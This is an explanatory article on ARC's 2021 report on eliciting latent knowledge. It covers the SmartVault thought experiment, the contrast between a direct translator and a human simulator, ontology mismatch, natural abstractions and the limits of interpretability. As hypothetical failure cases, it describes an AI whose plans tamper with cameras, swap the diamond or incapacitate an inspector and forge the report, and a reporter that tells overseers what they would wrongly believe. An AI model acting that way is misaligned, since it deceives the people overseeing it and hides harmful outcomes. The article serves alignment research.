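# Interpretability and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge: the 2021 report, the 2022 prize and mechanistic anomaly detection

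## The problem ARC posed in December 2021

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained machine-learning model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses to make its predictions but does not state in its output. The abstract of a talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, which Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gives the simple example of a model that predicts the next frame of a video. The model may infer the positions and velocities of the objects in the scene because these help it predict the frame, but it outputs only an image.

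Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), published a long report on the problem in December 2021 and called the problem central to alignment in its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*. That month, on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano defined alignment as an AI system trying to do what people want it to do. ELK is relevant to alignment wherever people train or select a system by how good its results look to them. If the system has information about those results that the people lack, bad results can look good without anyone noticing.

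ARC introduced the problem with an imaginary vault that has a diamond in it. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained models. ARC argued that, in the worst case, people could not use it to read the answer directly from a model, because the model might not think in human concepts. ARC then held a prize for proposals in early 2022, and in November 2022 it turned to a plan that does not require people to understand the model.

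### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report ARC wrote with Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a diamond kept in a building full of sensors and actuators. The actuators can stop very sophisticated burglars if they are operated in the right combination. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system does it instead.

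The core of that system is the predictor, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show. Given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts the footage that would follow. People rate the predicted footage as good or bad, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences, and the vault carries out the one whose predicted footage scores best. The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the actions, most of which are far too complicated for a person to follow.

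The weakness of the search is that it selects plans by their footage. A plan that keeps the thief out leads to footage of a diamond on its pedestal, but so does a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or one that tampers with the camera so that it always shows a diamond. The search rates all three equally. Christiano had told a similar story in an earlier essay, *My research methodology*, in which an AI system trained to design a computing cluster corrupts the benchmarks people use to estimate the cluster's performance.

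An owner might respond by installing more cameras, some pointed at the others. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to depend on it. It may stop working once the plans become sophisticated enough, and even while it works, the owner is adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system. Sending someone to inspect the vault has the same problem, because in the worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself. People could also refuse to build systems that choose incomprehensible plans based on their predicted results, but if such systems turn out to be very effective, someone may well deploy one anyway.

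Their preferred approach starts from the observation that the predictor already has the missing fact. The tampering makes the camera show something other than the room, and the predictor could not have forecast that footage correctly unless something inside it reflected the tampering. In this sense, the predictor "knows" that something is wrong. Christiano and colleagues describe signs of knowledge but do not define it formally. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation is reliably correlated with the fact, and the model predicts better because of that correlation. The owner could reject the plan if they got a truthful answer to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", even without knowing how the tampering worked.

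### Two reporters with the same score

To get that answer, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. The obvious way to train it is on questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, so that a person who sees the footage and the actions can follow everything, and it sometimes attempts sabotage so clumsy that anyone would spot it. People label these cases, and the reporter learns to reproduce the labels. The hope is that it will still answer honestly in cases too complicated for people to label. This seems plausible at first, because the predictor's internal state already represents what is going on, and putting that into words may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

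To show how the hope can fail, they fix a simple picture of how the predictor works: it reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of a probability model. Each node stands for a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. The net specifies how probable each value of a node is, given the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows leading into it), and multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

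P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Inference means fixing the observed nodes and computing the probabilities of the other nodes' values. In the predictor's Bayes net, one node represents the actions, another the earlier footage, and a third the later footage. The remaining nodes may represent anything from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the earlier footage and the actions, infers the rest, and outputs the later footage. The person who labels the training cases also has a Bayes net, with different nodes. She fixes the actions and both stretches of footage, infers the rest, and answers using the nodes relevant to the question.

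A predictor could work partly like a Bayes net, although no real neural network is a single tidy one, and Christiano and colleagues do not assume otherwise. A sound training method should not produce a dishonest reporter just because the predictor works this way.

ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which maps the predictor's nodes onto the human ones. Suppose the human net has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is there. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond, then sets the human node to the value that describes where it found it. It works from the predictor's model of the world, so if the diamond is gone in that model, it answers that the diamond is gone.

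The unwanted reporter is the human simulator. It takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, runs the human's inference on them, and gives the answer a person would give after watching the footage.

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues write both reporters out as code for a toy universe, Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die by fixed rules. The code comes down to two sums. Let w stand for a complete history of the world that the predictor considers possible, and P(w) for the probability it assigns to that history. The probability that each reporter gives to a statement Q is then:

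direct translator: the sum over all w of P(w) × (1 if Q is true in w, otherwise 0)

human simulator: the sum over all w of P(w) × P_human(Q, given what the sensors show in w)

The sums differ only in their last factor. When the footage makes the truth plain to a person, P_human is 1 if Q is true and 0 if it is false, so the sums are equal. When the tampering is perfect, P_human for "the diamond is in the room" stays close to 1 even in histories where the diamond is gone. For the vault, this gives the following answers.

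| What happens | What a viewer believes | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A robber takes it after clumsy tampering with the camera | It is gone | No | No |
| A robber takes it after flawless tampering | It is there | No | Yes |

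People can supply reliable labels for every row except the last, and the last is the one that matters.

Gradient descent trains a network through many small changes that each lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's answers are from the labels. Both reporters answer all the labelled questions correctly, so they have the same loss. Which of them training produces therefore depends on the inductive bias of the training process, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Christiano and colleagues object that nobody has an argument that this bias favours the direct translator, though they do not claim that it favours the human simulator. Collecting more of the same data will not supply such an argument, because the two reporters agree on every case that a person can judge correctly from the footage.

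A flexible enough network can always fit its training data and misbehave elsewhere, but some of these failures are easier to prevent than others. ARC sets aside the silliest examples, such as a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". Realistic regularization (a penalty added in training to favour one solution among several that fit) should get rid of those. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it follows a coherent rule. That rule even describes how the labels came about, since people produced them by watching footage.

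For that reason, labelling mistakes turn a tie between the two reporters into an advantage for the human simulator. Suppose a labeller overlooks some tampering and marks the diamond as safe. The human simulator repeats her inference and matches the label, while the direct translator answers correctly and gets a higher loss. Any systematic error has this effect, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the same problem earlier, put more weight on it than ARC did. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels and discuss possible remedies in an appendix. One is to penalise an answer only if people find it unambiguously worse than some alternative. Another is to have an AI critic point out how a labeller might be wrong, and a third is to recheck the few examples that push the reporter most strongly towards simulation. The precision they have in mind is high, since producing a billion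 labels without a mistake would require an error rate of about one in a billion.

Their main defence is that the bias should be fixed first, because if training preferred the direct translator given perfect labels, it would still prefer it given sufficiently few mistakes. That seems reasonable, but they don't say how few is few enough, and they concede that nobody can tell in advance whether real labels would be good enough.

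### The rules of the game

The training method above and the case that defeats it make up one round of a game that Christiano and colleagues describe between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a way the predictor might work that could make the strategy fail. The builder then describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker responds with a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may then argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that training would produce the good reporter after all. The breaker needs a new case if either argument succeeds, and otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

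In the report's next round, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the footage from her knowledge of what she did. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of, and she exploits number 9 while the viewers think only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the viewers gets the answer wrong, which gives the direct translator an advantage in training. The breaker replies with a better simulator, one that checks all hundred vulnerabilities before answering. This reporter matches the operator's labels but still fails when the AI exploits something people have no concept of, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt memory under conditions that look innocuous. Later rounds lead to ontology mismatch, the case where human concepts correspond to no simple part of the model's representation.

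Builders sometimes find a flaw in a failure story. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a story in which an AI predicts the world through a detailed low-level simulation of its physics. This turned out to be impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He then repaired the story by having the AI reason more heuristically, though still at a lower level than people do, or simply in alien terms, and the difficulty returned.

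ARC judges each round by a worst-case standard. It rejects a method that fails for any plausible way the predictor might work, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they fear that a method that works for AI systems of roughly human ability may break down soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to develop another. A method that works regardless of what the network has learned would not depend on a warning. They also expect the standard to speed up research, since researchers can rule out many ideas on paper in the time it takes to implement and test one. Christiano put the chance that worst-case ELK is solvable at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

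Critics of the method object that the breaker's predictors look nothing like real neural networks. Christiano replies in *My research methodology* that powerful networks, however messy, will probably take some steps that resemble logical deduction or Bayesian updating, and that he has seen no alignment scheme that works because a model is complicated. If a scheme fails on simple reasoning, he sees little reason to trust it on complex reasoning. This is a fair answer to the charge that the game is irrelevant. However, a breaker's victory shows only that a method comes without a guarantee, and it can't be used to estimate how often the method would fail on networks that people train.

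The standard is much more lenient about the questions. To win, the breaker has to argue that the model gave an unambiguously wrong answer even though it understood the question and had the information to answer correctly. If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, "the diamond is in the room" is plainly false. But if someone replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years, the right answer is debatable, and ARC does not require one. The reporter also does not have to explain ideas that people lack. Christiano and colleagues call this the narrow version of ELK. They think there is a good chance it would be enough for safety, because people who can tell that they are safe and have room to become wiser can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. The narrow version would not expose subtle manipulation, such as a ten-second advertisement chosen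 so that its viewer decides five years later to devote his life to making paperclips. For that they had only a tentative separate idea, which relies on comparing many possible futures that look equally good to the viewer beforehand.

A solution to ELK must also be competitive with what ARC calls the unaligned benchmark, the model one would train without trying to make its reports honest. It has to train with a similar amount of computation, run in similar time and do its original task about as well. Ideally, the extra computation also grows more slowly than the computation the benchmark needs. This matters because a safe system that needs many times more computation than an unsafe one may lose out to it. In *My research methodology*, Christiano therefore rejects uncompetitive methods as well as misaligned ones, although he expects that only experiments can measure the overhead of a given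 scheme.

Without this limit, one could hope to train AI assistants to teach people science until those people understand everything the predictor has learned and can label any case themselves. Christiano and colleagues reply that such assistants might take far more computation to train than the predictor did. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second could easily need much more computation.

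### Interpretability at the end of 2021

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network computes its outputs, by identifying its internal parts and what they do. In late 2021 it was a long way from reading beliefs off a large model. Researchers in the Circuits thread of the online journal *Distill* had tried to reverse engineer image models, including the classifier InceptionV1. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to transformers, the networks behind large language models, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published on 22 December, the same month as ARC's report. They compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They studied toy models with at most two layers, built only of attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another. GPT-3 had 96 layers and alternated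 attention with layers of ordinary neurons, called MLP layers. In the two-layer models they found "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it, and which account for much of how these models learn from the text in their input. They could reduce a one-layer model to look-up tables, but one table had about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to hold in mind. They had much less success with MLP layers and called this a major weakness of the work.

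## How a model's concepts can fail to match human concepts

Training doesn't rule out the human simulator because people produce the labels by watching the footage. One remedy is to collect labels that reflect more than a viewer can see. Christiano and colleagues try three ways of doing this, with the second and third each meant to fix the one before. The last fails because of ontology mismatch.

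### Three attempts at better training data

The first is the trusted operator who labels her own tricks. The breaker defeats this with a reporter that checks for every trick a person could have thought of. A perfect search would take too much computation. For example, the operator could encrypt a piece of text, and an equally clever viewer would need exponentially long to work out what it was. But the reporter only needs to search about as well as the predictor does. If the predictor correctly forecasts clean footage after a hack, it must have identified the hack, so a reporter that searches about as well can find it too. If the predictor misses the hack, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer. The labels therefore give the direct translator no advantage in either case.

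The breaker's reporter fails on tricks beyond human knowledge, so the builder can respond by expanding what people know. People revise their understanding of the world by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science", and AI assistants could speed this up. The assistants might be untrustworthy, but researchers have proposed ways to train them safely, including debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, which all split a task into subtasks until a person can check the smallest pieces. Christiano and colleagues assume these methods work as well as anyone could hope. The operator then learns from her assistants, devises tricks nobody could have devised before, and labels them correctly. A reporter that simulates ordinary human understanding gets those cases wrong.

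The breaker replies that gradient descent may need fewer resources than science to learn the same things, a problem ARC illustrates with AlphaFold. Nothing ensures that gradient descent's changes to a network resemble the steps people take to understand something. Within a competitive budget, a bad reporter can simulate the best-informed people that the budget allows. It matches all their labels but fails when the AI exploits something that even they haven't learned. This counterexample is weaker than the previous one. Christiano and colleagues claim only that it looks plausible, and they accept that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, though they did not see how such an argument would go.

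If gradient descent finds better models than science does, people could adopt them. Imitative generalization is a speculative method for doing this. A program searches over possible changes to the human Bayes net. For each change, a trained model estimates how people who adopted it would predict the data with help from AI assistants. The search selects the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable. Ideally, the selected change adds something, such as a better account of transistors, and leaves the nodes for diamonds and robbers unchanged. A person could then use the resulting net to operate the vault and answer questions about what happened.

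In the worst case, the best net has no node for "diamond", or it keeps the node but changes its meaning, which is just as bad, and worse if nobody notices. People who adopt this net can predict the footage extremely well, but they no longer know how to identify the diamond in their own model of the world, so they can label only the footage.

Christiano and colleagues leave open the possibility that the problem can be solved. They imagine that aliens who simulate our universe give us the code, along with the program that turns the simulation into video. Discovering the rules of the simulation might have taken people tens of thousands of years. Matching its parts to familiar things might take only a few years, because people could watch it run and the right match might be obvious once they found it. But there is no description of how people would recognise the right match in whatever net training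 might produce. Without one, a search for a reporter could end in a human simulator again. Finding this match is called ontology identification, and anyone who tries to read a model's beliefs from its internals has to do it.

### Kinds of mismatch

The easiest mismatch to picture is a difference in physics. People might think in terms of rigid bodies and liquids while the AI model represents atoms in empty space, or they might use the standard model of particle physics while the AI model represents everything as vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues consider such examples useful but not very likely. They also expect these to be among the easier cases, since scientists could follow how the new structures give rise to the old ones.

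A model could also work with higher-level abstractions that people lack. It might make long-range forecasts from principles about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any individual wants or believes. It would still be good at predicting what individuals say, so there is a risk that a reporter trained on it would learn to repeat what people would say about a situation, because that is easier than working out what the principles imply about it.

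Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the model's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human concepts, and a person might not recognise them as concepts at all. They guess that heuristics about how to think might be so entangled with beliefs about the world that nobody could separate them, or that the model might reason directly from a mass of correlations with no hierarchy. They find the worry easier to illustrate with large language models. People who look inside one find some structures and computations they recognise and many they don't. The rest may consist of familiar concepts that researchers have yet to identify, or it may be quite alien, with no short explanation, and models may become harder to understand as they reach and pass human ability. A model like that would still predict text, but it would be less and less clear whether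 it used words to express its own beliefs or to predict what a person would say. This was speculation about the models of 2021. They also considered the optimistic view plausible, but said they did not know enough to be confident in it.

Christiano and colleagues were also unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. The other large difficulty they name is learned optimization, where the predictor itself learns or plans while it runs. To speed up its forecasts, for example, it might train a small model of how the objects in a room interact. That model may contain knowledge of its own, so the reporter would have to solve a miniature version of ELK for it, and could end up training an inner reporter that simulates humans. They put this case aside because they couldn't see how to work on it before solving the simpler problem of ontology identification.

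### The Game of Life example

The vault story never specifies what the predictor's nodes are, so a sceptic might doubt that the two reporters would give different answers. Christiano and colleagues can state everything exactly in the Game of Life. Its world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three becomes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead.

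The predictor has learned these rules. It assigns a probability to each possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with the observations so far, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. It then uses these probabilities to predict the next observations. People in this world see only the total number of live cells in each area of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. They infer objects from how these totals change, and their ontology is a short list of such objects.

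| Object | Number of cells | Behaviour | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Two objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active decays to it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays to it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6–8 | Flickers between these sizes | Active decays to it on 1% of steps |
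| D | 5 | Moves diagonally at speed 1 | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves horizontally or vertically at speed 2 | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

"Active" and "Stable" are catch-all categories for whatever people find confusing. People can answer many questions with this list. For example, if a D is at location (4, 10) at step 30, they expect it at (5, 11) at step 34. They don't know that a D is a glider, a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps.

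Every question in the example asks for the probability that a certain object O is at a certain place at a certain time. Let c stand for a history of cells, and h for a history of objects as people conceive of them. P(c) is the probability the predictor gives to c after taking the observations into account. The reporters then compute:

direct translator: the sum over all c of P(c) × (1 if the cell pattern for O is at that place and time in c, otherwise 0)

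human simulator: the sum over all c of P(c) × [the sum over all h of P_human(h, given the totals that c produces) × (1 if O is at that place and time in h, otherwise 0)]

The direct translator needs a dictionary that lists the cell pattern for each object, but the human simulator can do without one because it works out the totals people would see and what they would conclude from them.

Both reporters give the right answer about an ordinary glider in plain view. But the grid could contain a machine that imitates the signs of a glider where there is none. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, a follow-up from December 2022, confirms that such machines are possible, at least if the sensors are part of the grid. If the predictor has modelled the machine correctly, the direct translator finds no five-cell pattern and answers that there is no glider, while the human simulator answers that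 there is one.

The reporters also differ in the length of their descriptions. A glider fits into a box of three by three cells, so nine bits specify it at a given moment, and the direct translator's dictionary is tiny. The human simulator is longer because it needs all the rules for how objects behave, so a training method that favoured short descriptions would favour the direct translator. But if the objects people talk about are large enough patterns, the human simulator can have the shorter description. The dictionary has to record every cell, so its length grows linearly with the size of the patterns, while people's account of an object grows more slowly. A spaceship that covers a million cells might still just move diagonally at speed 1, and people could describe its movement in as few words as a glider's.

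Christiano and colleagues make the same argument about running time. The direct translator has to compare every cell of a pattern with the grid, which takes time proportional to the pattern's size. They assume that people observe larger objects more coarsely, so that the time needed to check a human explanation against those observations grows more slowly. Penalties on long or slow reporters could therefore favour the human simulator.

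These growth rates are assumptions, and the linear one holds only for patterns without much regularity. A short rule can generate some very large patterns, so their dictionary entries would be short, just as a few words can describe a number made of a million sevens. The breaker's objection still stands, because the breaker needs only one possible case. The example also shows that a mismatch can occur even when an exact translation exists. Here, cells can be translated exactly into objects whatever the size of the patterns, but very large patterns make the translation long, and training may then not select it.

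People in such a world can also have a definite concept without knowing what it corresponds to. In the version that ARC published in 2022, scientists observe the grid through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors fired independently, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps. It does so on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, but they don't know that it consists of five cells.

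They then train a model that reproduces this correlation and look inside it for an explanation. If they treat all the cells as independent, they predict no correlation. They do much better by adding one chain of events, in which five cells form a glider by chance, nothing gets in its way, and it crosses both sensors. This chain predicts the pattern on about 0.004% of steps, close enough to show that they have found the main cause. They can then check whether the same chain occurred in a new case. The explanation includes the glider's chance formation, so it may not apply to gliders that arise in unusual ways, such as those from a glider gun, a structure that emits one glider after another. ARC suggested defining the glider as the latest common cause of both sensors firing, but was not sure this would work.

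### Earlier statements of the problem

The earliest account that ARC knew of is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). It considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its own picture of the world. Suppose its programmers teach it classical physics and tell it to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts quantum mechanics, its new picture may contain no atoms, in which case the goal no longer has a clear meaning.

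His proposal was to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one, with a probability for each possible match, and to let the agent value the new state accordingly. Write φ for this translation and ψ for the one in the opposite direction. Each model has a table T of the probabilities of moving from one state to another, one for each action x, and a table A of the probabilities of each sensor reading. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the aim is to choose φ and ψ so that this quantity is as small as possible:

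Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term is small if we can translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get close to what the new model predicts directly. The second term is the same test in the other direction, and the last two compare the predicted sensor readings.

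De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best result from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The agent therefore still heads for the right-hand end, as common sense would suggest. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies. It also relies on the two models having similar structure, which he expected because both describe the same reality. In a messy mismatch, two models could both predict well but have little structure in common. Christiano and colleagues think the proposal fails for similar reasons to penalties on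 reporters.

De Blanc worked at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Researchers at MIRI developed the question as ontology identification, the problem of mapping an AI's model of the world onto a human's so that goals people define in their own terms can be translated into the AI's. The goal in earlier discussions was often a translation good enough to judge actions that push the world into unfamiliar states. ELK is less demanding because it requires correct answers only about plain matters such as tampering. It also concerns a model that gradient descent has already trained, whereas de Blanc's agent begins with an ontology that its programmers understand and then replaces it.

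The alignment researcher John Wentworth posed a similar question, which he called the pointers problem. He asked which functions of which variables, if any, in the world or in another model of it correspond to the hidden variables in an agent's model. Christiano and colleagues consider this essentially the same problem as ontology identification.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth has also given a reason to expect severe mismatches to be rare. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different learners will arrive at similar abstractions. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which argues against the hypothesis, describes these abstractions as relatively simple summaries of the information that matters for prediction. In *What Does The Natural Abstraction Framework Say About ELK?*, Wentworth (2022) applied the idea to the vault, arguing that if the things people recognise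 are natural abstractions, a search for natural abstractions inside the predictor should find structure that people can understand. He noted that the framework was still under development. If the hypothesis is true, the direct translator may stay simple enough for training to find, and ARC's worst case may never arise in practice.

*Natural Abstractions*, a review that criticises the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment, separates the claim that learners converge on similar abstractions from the claim that these abstractions consist of information that many parts of the world carry redundantly. The distinction is useful because the evidence for convergence and the mathematics of redundancy support different conclusions.

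There is considerable evidence that different learners converge on similar concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which is too few to single out the right meaning among all possible ones, so babies must have largely divided the world into concepts before they hear the word. The paper also cites Cunningham et al. (2023), which found interpretable features in language models, and Huh et al. (2024), which suggests that different neural networks largely converge on common representations. Engineers have also merged language models successfully, although the merged models often start from the same network, which would explain some of the similarity.

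This evidence bears less directly on ELK. Babies and adults have the same kind of brain, and language models learn from text in which people have already expressed their concepts. Two networks could also share concepts that people lack. Interpretable features show that a network has something in common with people, but not how much of its computation remains uninterpretable.

Wentworth and Lorell themselves contribute a theorem about when translation is certain to be possible. Alice and Bob each have a probability model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, and they agree on how probable every outcome is. Each model contains a hidden variable, or latent, that accounts for everything connecting X₁ and X₂. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. She can be sure of this exactly when hers is a natural latent, which means that it satisfies two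 conditions:

- **Mediation:** given the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas comes close to satisfying both. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, one chunk contains almost no further information about a distant one.

The proof starts with redundancy, which lets Alice compute her latent from either X₁ or X₂ and get the same value. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and two independent quantities can be certain to agree only if neither varies. So Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob could use that satisfies mediation. X₁ and X₂ each satisfy mediation trivially, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, as redundancy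 requires.

The theorem partly fills a gap in ARC's argument. Christiano and colleagues had no precise account of why a function from the predictor's nodes to a human node should exist. Under the theorem's assumptions, such a function must exist if the human node is a natural latent. The theorem would also help de Blanc's agent. If the agent's quantum model makes the same predictions about the gas and accounts for the correlations between the chunks, then temperature is approximately a function of the quantum variables, even though the model no longer contains atoms.

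The theorem helps much less with the vault. It establishes that a function exists without limiting how complicated it is, and the Game of Life example already assumes an exact function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Redundancy is also a demanding condition. If X₁ and X₂ are footage from two cameras, a natural latent must be recoverable from either camera's footage alone. After flawless tampering, neither camera shows whether the diamond is there, so the diamond's presence is not a natural latent of the footage. The owner could choose other parts of the world, such as the light at different points around the pedestal, but she and the predictor would have to agree on those parts, and ELK matters most when the predictor knows more than she does.

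The theorem also has an approximate version, but it measures average error, which can hide failures in rare cases. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch almost always reveals the result of the first, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. These make up only about 6% of cases, but for them the two results are close to equally likely. Similarly, "the diamond is in the room" might translate almost perfectly on average and still fail whenever the tampering is clever enough.

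Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ share some quantity that each of them determines, and are otherwise independent. Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, because a different division may produce a different natural latent. This gives some support to the objection in the title of another post critical of the hypothesis, *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*.

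Where natural latents exist, Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive reasons, without proof, to expect capable systems to use them. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between the observations, so a system with limited room for information will tend to store it. It is also the largest variable that every observation reveals, so a system with unreliable inputs will tend to track it. Together with the evidence on language and neural networks, these reasons make it likely that a trained model will represent everyday things such as diamonds in a form that people could recognise. That might be enough for the vault, since the reporter only has to say where the diamond is, not explain the trick. However, the evidence comes from ordinary situations, so it is much less informative about whether that representation would still follow the real diamond under a plan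 that no person could understand.

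## Why the report doubted that interpretability could read off the answer

If a predictor represents the diamond in a form that people could recognise, the most direct way to learn where the diamond is would be to find that representation. This is the hope behind using mechanistic interpretability for ELK. A researcher who works out how the predictor computes its forecasts doesn't have to train a reporter to imitate anyone's answers, but she might still end up with a human simulator.

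Christiano and colleagues discuss this idea in a few paragraphs of an appendix on related work, with the Circuits research on image models as their example. They take it seriously, but they argue that in the hard cases the researcher faces the same choice between reporters as before. Laid out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a single neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room, people can find that neuron and read it.
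2. In the worst case there is no such neuron, and "the diamond is in the room" corresponds to a very complicated function of the predictor's activations, perhaps more complicated than the predictor itself.
3. Once researchers allow interpretations that complicated, they also allow interpretations that invent the human concepts instead of finding them in the network.
4. Researchers therefore need a way to decide which interpretation is correct.
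5. If they could define it fully, they could also use it to train a reporter, and it would plausibly solve ELK.
6. If they can't define it, they don't know whether their methods will still work on more powerful models.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* concludes that interpretability does not avoid the ELK problem in the worst case, because choosing the right interpretation is as hard as choosing the right reporter.

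### A neuron for the diamond

In the easiest case, one neuron (a single unit of the network, whose activation is one number) represents whether there is a diamond in the room. A researcher could search the neurons by hand for the one whose activation is high when the diamond is there and low when it is gone, and consult that neuron instead of the camera. Fine-tuning, which here means training the existing model further to answer questions about the diamond, would work about as well. A penalty on reporters that read many neurons would favour a reporter that reads only this neuron.

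Even here, the researcher could choose the wrong neuron. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the predictor might also have a neuron that represents "a human thinks there is a diamond". It might need one if, for example, the footage shows guards whose behaviour depends on what they believe. The two neurons have the same values in every case the researcher can check, just as the two reporters give the same answers.

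Christiano and colleagues suggest that researchers might tell the neurons apart by their relationships to other neurons, though they don't describe the test. One possible test is to trace how information about a thief's movements affects each neuron. It should affect the diamond neuron whether or not anyone sees the thief, but affect the belief neuron only through whatever represents the guards' view of the room. Researchers could study these connections in ordinary cases, without any examples of flawless tampering. This is a clear advantage of looking inside the model, because more labels of the same kind could not reveal these connections.

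One trustworthy neuron could also help with other questions. Christiano and colleagues point out in a footnote that a reporter that correctly answers even a single question would be of some use, because a general reporter could then be trained and required to agree with it. They don't say how much this would help. The general reporter might answer truthfully about the diamond because it has to, and still repeat what people believe about everything else.

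### When the mapping is more complicated than the model

ELK is hard when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the network's activations. In the worst case, explaining how the activations correspond to human concepts requires a longer description than the predictor itself does.

A translation of a model can be longer than the model itself if the model applies a few simple rules an enormous number of times. The laws of physics, for example, are short compared with a list of all the arrangements of atoms that count as a diamond in a room. The Game of Life example has the same feature on a small scale. But a predictor of real footage would also need information about which arrangements of atoms are likely to begin with, including those that make up people. Christiano and colleagues accept that this information must be quite complex, since it includes everything the predictor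 has learned about human psychology. A translation longer than the whole predictor therefore looks like an extreme case, and they don't estimate how likely it is.

The argument requires only that the correct translation be longer than an account of how people reason. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it takes 10 million bits to describe how the predictor's activations correspond to human concepts, and 1 million bits to describe how a person gets from footage to beliefs. A researcher who accepts only interpretations shorter than 10 million bits rules out the correct one. If she accepts longer ones, she also accepts an interpretation that takes only the predicted footage from the network and supplies all the human reasoning itself. This interpretation will contain a diamond, a robber and a camera, related just as she expects, because human reasoning relates them that way.

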